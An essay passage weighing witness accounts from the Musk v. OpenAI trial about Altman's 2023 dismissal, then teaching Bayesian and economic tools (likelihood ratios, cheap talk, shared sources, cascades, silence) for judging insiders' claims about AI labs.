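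A similar argument took place over Brockman's private journal, which Musk had obtained through the lawsuit. A journal nobody expects to publish would normally rank near the top as evidence. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of picking out snippets that meant something else in context, and published a longer passage of Musk's 2017 remarks about turning the nonprofit into a company. OpenAI also selected its passages, so a reader who has only the two sides' extracts should at least read both and look for what comes immediately before and after the disputed words.

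Expert witnesses can make an unproven allegation sound like a finding. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board couldn't accept it if its chief executive released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was needed. Schizer had no knowledge of those facts himself and was assuming that Musk's lawyer would prove them. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had been paid between $300,000 and $375,000.

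Most people learned about the trial from news reports, which introduced mistakes. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati saying Altman was "creating chaos" among executives. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk. Murati almost certainly meant Altman, because she was talking about her time as technology chief and Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018.

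The Mendocino Voice reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but the company had already dissolved it that May. Either she or the reporter mixed up the dates.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests a year-long investigation. In his deposition, Sutskever had said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he gathered the screenshots after the directors asked for them. Where a transcript exists, it is worth reading the answer itself.

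### What the witnesses stood to gain

Almost everyone who testified had money or a career at stake. Brockman, a defendant, said his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk owns a competing AI company. Murati, who testified by recording, has also founded one, but she didn't ask for Altman's removal.

Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that OpenAI's board had voiced extreme concern about ChatGPT being released without any communication with the board. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. These ties don't make her testimony false, but it would be hard to rely on if it were the only evidence that the board was unhappy about the launch.

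Sutskever had a financial interest in protecting OpenAI. In his deposition he refused, on his lawyer's instructions, to say what his shares in the company were worth, but at the trial he put them at about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because he couldn't think who else would be. He still testified that its chief executive had shown a consistent pattern of lying, and people rarely invent things that could cost them so much. But he had also helped to organise the chief executive's dismissal, which nearly destroyed OpenAI, so he had a reason to present the dismissal as justified.

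### Was the dismissal about safety?

The board's public statement in November 2023 said that Altman had hindered its work by not being "consistently candid" with it, and didn't mention safety. The next day Lightcap told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that they hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

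These statements came within days of the event, and Shear had no obvious reason to protect Altman. He had also asked about the directors' reasons before taking the job. The law firm WilmerHale later came to the same conclusion, though Tech Brew notes, citing the New Yorker, that its review produced no written report.

The directors' testimony two and a half years later largely agrees with their original statement. McCauley named "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, and said the directors had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them. Toner also testified about the decision, AP reported, and has said publicly that the board could no longer believe Altman. Sutskever complained that Altman lied and divided his executives. He said, for example, that Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company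 would be run.

Murati described her concern as "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". That is a complaint about management, and she would presumably have made it about the head of a company outside AI too. She also said she had wanted Altman to stay, pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, and feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

Some of the alleged falsehoods, however, were about safety checks. Murati testified under oath to the one about skipping the safety board. Hagey reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The two specific allegations come from different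 people, which makes the general complaint more credible than if both had come from Murati.

| Account | Reason for the dismissal | Where safety comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Board's statement, 2023 | Lack of candour | Not mentioned |
| Sutskever | Lying; dividing executives | Altman's conduct didn't help the goal of safe AGI; second-hand claim about GPT-4 Turbo |
| Toner, in public statements | Board could no longer believe Altman | Inaccurate information about safety processes |
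| McCauley | Couldn't trust what Altman said | Stakes were about to rise, so oversight mattered more |
| Murati | Didn't support it; said Altman contradicted himself | A false statement about skipping the safety board |
| Altman | Says the board gave him little explanation | He denies being dishonest |

Altman testified that the directors offered little beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. Other evidence fits his testimony. Sutskever kept the memo from him, and even Murati, who had supplied most of its screenshots, thought the directors owed people a better explanation.

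In all these accounts, the directors' stated reason was about trust. None mentions a dangerous model that the directors were trying to stop, so the popular theory that the board had seen something terrifying has no support from anyone who was in the room. In all of them, the directors also explained themselves badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The witnesses disagree about whether Altman was dishonest. He attributes much of the trouble to avoiding conflict, and someone who tells two people what each wants to hear may not see himself as lying to either. Accounts also differ on Murati's part in initiating his dismissal. In a March article, Mike Isaac (2024) of the New York Times reported that she had taken her concerns to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. She told staff that she had only answered when directors came to her, and that Altman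 had already heard everything she told them. Sutskever's testimony confirms that she supplied a great deal of material, but doesn't show who approached whom.

The best evidence that safety played a larger part is Sutskever's testimony that, the following weekend, Anthropic discussed a merger in which it would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that he was the only one opposed. Directors who saw OpenAI as an ordinary company would hardly have considered giving it to a smaller competitor known mainly for its caution. But by then the executives were telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, so the directors may simply have been looking for anyone who could run it. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles.

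Toner and Altman were also in conflict before the dismissal. In October 2023 she published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported removing her from the board. The dispute could have given Toner a motive to vote Altman out before she was removed herself, but it can't explain the whole decision, because Sutskever voted with her a few weeks later.

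On balance, the directors dismissed Altman because they didn't believe what he told them, and found this intolerable because of what OpenAI was building. McCauley's point about the rising stakes connects these two reasons. A board that meets every few weeks can't test a model itself and relies on the chief executive to report what the safety reviewers found. It is therefore reasonable to cite the dismissal as evidence that the directors didn't think they could oversee safety under Altman, which is a serious matter even if they were mistaken about him. The dismissal should not be cited as evidence that OpenAI's models were dangerous in 2023.

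### What the trial left open

The jury never decided whether Altman had been honest. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Fortune (2026) reported that they didn't rule on the merits of his complaint about OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit structure. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also didn't need to consider whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. The verdict was only advisory, but AP reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. PBS reported the same day that Musk vowed to appeal.

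OpenAI's supporters can fairly say that it won the case, but not that the court cleared Altman of lying to his board, because nobody asked the jury whether he had. Musk's supporters can't treat the witnesses' criticisms of Altman as findings either.

Gonzalez Rogers also limited what the lawyers could ask. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). She wanted them to stick to whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. Some safety evidence got in anyway. Musk talked about his fears for humanity, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side hired at $5,000 an hour, listed AI's dangers.

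Because of this limit, the fact that witnesses seldom mentioned dangerous AI is only weak evidence that it didn't worry them. A director who had worried about it in 2023 might have had no opportunity to say so. Lawyers could still ask about the dismissal. When Sutskever's lawyer complained that these questions were irrelevant, Eddy replied that a magistrate judge had already ruled that the events of November 2023 were relevant. The directors could therefore explain why they acted, and McCauley and Sutskever talked mostly about honesty.

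The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo could still be settled. Kwon could say what he told Altman, and the safety board's records should show whether it reviewed the model before OpenAI released it.

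## Combining several accounts into one judgement

Until someone produces the safety board's records on GPT-4 Turbo, readers have to judge the dispute from Mira Murati's testimony, Ilya Sutskever's memo and Sam Altman's denial that he was dishonest. Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo are not independent accusations, because Sutskever was repeating what Murati had told him. Probability theory gives a way to combine such accounts without counting the same evidence twice.

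### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation starts with how likely the claim seemed before anyone spoke, written as odds. A 20% chance is one chance for and four against, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. For each new piece of evidence, estimate how likely it would be if the claim were true, and divide that by how likely it would be if the claim were false. The result is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by it gives the new odds:

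posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses the rule in this form. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose an executive says that safety is the company's top priority. Perhaps 99% of executives at careful companies would say this, and 97% at careless ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. If we had put the chance that the company is careful at 20%, the statement would raise it to about 20.3%. The executive may be sincere, but the statement is almost useless as evidence because nearly everyone in that job would make it.

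The same statement or action can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. For example, Jacob Coxon made a sacrifice by resigning, which is much better evidence that he fears AI might kill everyone than that AI will actually do so.

### When a report is a reason to believe

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a listener needs a reason to trust a speaker. One view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces to David Hume, is that people should believe a report only if they have positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable. The opposing view goes back to Thomas Reid and holds that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it.

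The case of a traveller who asks a stranger for directions favours Reid's view, because she seems entitled to believe the answer although she knows nothing about the stranger. An anonymous blogger's claim is a harder case for Reid, because a reader also has no specific reason to doubt it, yet believing it on that basis alone seems gullible.

The disagreement makes little practical difference for insiders' accounts, because readers usually know of reasons to doubt them, such as shares, grievances and rivalries, as well as reasons to trust them. One objection to Hume's approach, that nobody is reliable in general, is more useful. A friend can be an excellent guide to her own taste in music and a poor one to politics. Similarly, a pretraining researcher may deserve a high ratio on how fast models are improving and a low one on what the chief executive told the board.

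### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants the listener to act somewhat differently than the truth would justify, the speaker can credibly convey only a broad category rather than exact information. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the listener can learn.

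*Cheap Talk*, a lecture by Wolitzky (2024), works through a simple version in which each side's loss grows with the square of the error. To apply it to a lab, suppose a model's safety lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the company wants the public to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. If the public believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to every one, so the public can't rely on them. The company can credibly convey only whether the true figure is above or below 0.3. "Our model is safe" then covers everything from 0.3 to 1. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, nothing it says is informative.

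A speaker who always wants the same response can still give useful information by comparing two things. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller wants a buyer to take one of two products and doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the truth raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Reporters could therefore ask a lab's spokesperson which of two safeguards is weaker, instead of whether the model is safe.

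*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from lying without consequences to sharing information that the listener can verify. Sworn testimony and securities filings fall in between, because a false statement in either can bring prosecution or a lawsuit.

### Did the lab override its safety staff?

Suppose a lab is accused of releasing a model against the advice of its own safety staff. The figures in this example are illustrative. A reader who thinks labs do this in about one in five disputed releases starts with a 20% probability that the accusation is true, or odds of 1 to 4.

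A former safety researcher then says, under her own name, that her team advised against the release and the chief executive went ahead. The reader thinks there is a 30% chance that she would say this if it had happened, and a 10% chance that she would say it if it hadn't, since she might resent the company or remember a heated argument as a formal recommendation. That gives a ratio of 3. A newspaper and a technology website report the same thing, each citing an unnamed employee. The reader can't judge the motives of unnamed people, so he gives each report a ratio of 2.

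| Evidence | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The researcher's statement | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The newspaper's report | 2 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| The website's report, from a different employee | 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The website's report, from the same employee | 1 | 3 to 2 | 60% |

Multiplying all three ratios is correct only if nothing but the truth of the accusation would make the reports agree. Two people who both watched the chief executive overrule the team will agree, and this is no problem, because they are describing something that happened. But if the newspaper and the website both spoke to the same mistaken employee, their reports would agree even though the accusation was false.

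Now the company denies the accusation. Suppose it would deny a true accusation 90% of the time and a false one 95% of the time. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.95, which lowers the estimate from 60% to 59%. Starting from 75%, it would fall to 74%.

Under the same assumptions, a missing denial is much more informative than a denial. The company would fail to deny a true accusation 10% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a ratio of 2, which would raise a 60% probability to 75%. This applies only to a company that normally answers such stories. If a company never comments on personnel or unreleased models, "no comment" also has a ratio near 1.

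To make its denial believable, a company has to do something it probably couldn't do if it were guilty, such as publishing a favourable written recommendation from its safety team. If the company is ten times more likely to be able to produce one when the accusation is false than when it is true, publishing it lowers the estimated probability of guilt from 60% to 13%.

### Reports that share a source

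Most people don't correct for shared sources, even when they notice them. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 American adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that cited the same expert. Both groups also read a pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side.

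On a 100-point scale, four articles citing four experts made people 15 points more confident in the optimistic view than a single article did. Four articles citing the same expert made them 13 points more confident, and the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Participants generally remembered which experts the articles had cited, so forgetfulness doesn't explain the result.

One possible defence is that four journalists who choose the same expert are each vouching for that expert. Yousif and colleagues tested this by replacing the articles with essays about a Swedish tax policy, written by students who lacked the expertise to check anything. With these essays, the gap between one source and four was only 1 point.

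Counting a shared source once is a good rule, but slightly too strict. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a case where two friends predict a thunderstorm. The listener starts at 50%, and the first friend's prediction raises this to 68%. If the second friend saw a different weather report, the estimate rises to 82%. If both saw the same report, it still rises, but only to 76%, because the second friend confirms that the first passed the report on correctly.

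In the lab example, 60% is therefore right if nobody doubts that the newspaper quoted the lab's employee accurately. If there is some doubt, the website's report adds a little evidence, and the answer lies between 60% and 75%.

Pilditch and colleagues also describe a harder problem, which newspaper readers usually face. If a third friend talks to the other two and passes on only a conclusion, the standard mathematical model can't calculate how much weight to give it. Someone has to judge how well the third friend allowed for the overlap and enter the answer by hand. Mills is in the third friend's position, since she heard from more than two dozen people about unreleased models and gave readers a single account.

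Readers can easily miss repetition even when speakers are named. In the same article, Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, as writing that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Hubinger was quoting an essay by Dario Amodei. A reader who saw the sentence in the essay, Hubinger's post and Axios might remember three warnings. Hubinger's repetition is useful because it shows that he agrees with Amodei, but it adds no new observation.

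### Cascades

People can also come to agree by watching one another, even if each began with separate information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation where it makes sense for someone to copy those who acted earlier, whatever their own information suggests.

In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see earlier people's choices but not their clues. The first person follows their own clue. If the first two people both adopt, the third should adopt too, even with a clue against it, because two adoptions are stronger evidence than one clue. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice, since the third would have adopted anyway,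 so the fourth reasons the same way and adopts too, as does everyone after that.

If each clue is right 70% of the time, the formula Bikhchandani and colleagues derive gives a 75% chance that a long line of people settles on the right choice, which is barely better than one person alone. About a quarter of the time, everyone settles on the wrong one. If they had shared their clues instead of only their decisions, a large group would almost always have been right.

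An engineer who is unsure about a model's safety might see that two respected colleagues have signed an open letter inside the lab, assume they know something, and sign too. The five-hundredth signature may then add almost no evidence to the first few. Staff with doubts might also see calm senior colleagues and conclude that the model must be fine. Mills reports that several employees at frontier companies think executives have become out of touch with the severity of the risks. Those employees may each have seen this for themselves, or they may have picked up the phrase from each other.

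Cascades are fragile because they depend on little information, so a single new public fact can reverse them. A sudden change of mood at a lab is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It helps to ask people what they thought before they knew their colleagues' views, and what they had seen for themselves.

### Ten colleagues with the same date

Suppose ten researchers at one lab all say AGI will arrive in 2029. They have seen the same internal results, use the company's definition of AGI, and discuss the subject at lunch. These researchers have all three of the links between sources that Pilditch and colleagues distinguish: shared evidence, a shared background and direct conversation.

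Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. When all the sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, that number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If the errors of ten colleagues have a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the ten count as about 1.8 independent forecasters. A thousand such colleagues would still count as slightly fewer than two. If each of the ten typically misses by four years, their average would miss by about three years, while the average of ten independent forecasts would miss by about 15 months.

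An eleventh colleague would add only about 0.015 of an independent forecaster. An equally accurate person whose errors were uncorrelated with the colleagues' errors would add one full forecaster, or 66 times as much. Such a person is hard to find, because outsiders who don't share the lab's assumptions usually haven't seen its data either. Still, someone collecting timelines should prefer one person from each of five organisations to fifty people from one organisation.

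The formula doesn't cover differences in how people define AGI, so all ten colleagues could be right about 2029 by the lab's definition and wrong by the reader's.

### Silence as evidence

When nobody at a lab complains, it may be because nothing is wrong. Young and colleagues argue that silence is informative when a speaker would like to say something but can't say it honestly. How much a listener can conclude from silence depends on what the speaker wants people to believe, whether the speaker knows the truth, and how much the speaker would lose by lying.

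They tested whether people reason this way by asking 325 British adults about a politician who ignored a question on whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants were more confident that the reforms had failed when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, than when it was a junior member. They were also more confident when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street. Their answers closely matched a probability model's predictions, but the study didn't test whether people are right about what real politicians' silence means.

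Unlike the minister, worried employees have something to say and may be afraid to say it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab skipped a promised safety test. If it did, ten testers know, and each has a 30% chance of complaining publicly. Nobody would complain if the lab had run the test. If the testers decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet about a skipped test is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. So if none of them complains, the reader's suspicion should fall to less than 1%.

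Now suppose the testers would lose their equity if they spoke, and each has only a 1% chance of complaining if the lab skipped the test. All ten would then keep quiet about 90% of the time, so their silence reduces the suspicion only to 18%. The number of silent testers makes little difference here, because the same contract silences all of them. A reader who thinks the lab is equally likely to be either kind should end up at about 10%.

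Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made it more like the lab where people are afraid to speak, at least for those who had left. Silence from former staff became more informative once the company released them from those agreements, but silence from current staff may have become less informative after it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

The absence of complaints should therefore reassure a reader only if employees would have known about the problem, could have spoken without serious loss, and had a way to reach the public. It is more reassuring when staff at the same lab complain about other things. Readers should be similarly careful about what they infer from a company's silence. OpenAI has not published its evidence against the three researchers, but outsiders can infer very little from that, because employers often keep such evidence private even when they are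 in the right.

### The objection to made-up numbers

A fair objection is that nobody knows whether the researcher's statement deserves a ratio of 3 or 1.5, and that an answer of 60% makes a guess look like a measurement. Intelligence agencies have argued about this for decades. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. The US National Intelligence Council said it avoided precise figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

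Describing a probability in words can also mislead. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff judged in 1961 that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

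Friedman and colleagues also tested the objection on 888,328 forecasts of world events. Rounding the forecasters' percentages into broader categories, such as the seven that American intelligence analysts use, consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The finer distinctions therefore contained information, even though they came from personal judgement.

That result only partly supports using invented ratios. The forecasters answered questions with clear outcomes, such as whether a candidate would win an election, but outsiders may never learn whether a lab overrode its staff. Nobody has shown that readers can tell a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 3.

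The better reason to write the numbers down is that doing so shows which assumption the conclusion depends on. The table below repeats the lab example, varying the starting estimate made before any denial.

| Starting estimate | Newspaper and website have different sources | They share one source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 40% |
| 20% | 75% | 60% |
| 40% | 89% | 80% |

The choice of starting estimate changes the answer by more than 30 points, while whether the two outlets share a source changes it by 9 to 17. Looking up how often labs have released models against advice is therefore more useful than trying to identify the anonymous employee. The researcher's credibility also matters a great deal. If the outlets share a source, lowering her ratio from 3 to 1.5 reduces the estimate from 60% to 43%, making the accusation more likely false than true.

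Two people who disagree about the lab can compare their ratios to find out why. One may distrust the researcher while the other thinks badly of labs in general, and different evidence would settle each point. People can still choose ratios to reach the answer they wanted, but writing them down lets others see this and object.

The final figure is best treated as a range, and how certain it needs to be depends on what the reader plans to do with it. A range of 40% to 75% is plenty for a regulator deciding whether to ask for the safety team's written advice, but far from enough to justify calling the chief executive a liar.

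### A checklist

1. Write down the exact claim, and what document or event would show it to be false.
2. Choose a starting estimate from how often such things happen, before weighing the new accounts.
3. For each account, ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if the claim were false.
4. Trace each account back to a person who saw something, and count that person once.
5. Find out whether the sources share data or definitions, or had heard each other's opinions first.
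6. Give weight to silence only if people knew about the problem and could afford to speak.
7. Change each number in turn, and look for more evidence on the one that moves the answer most.
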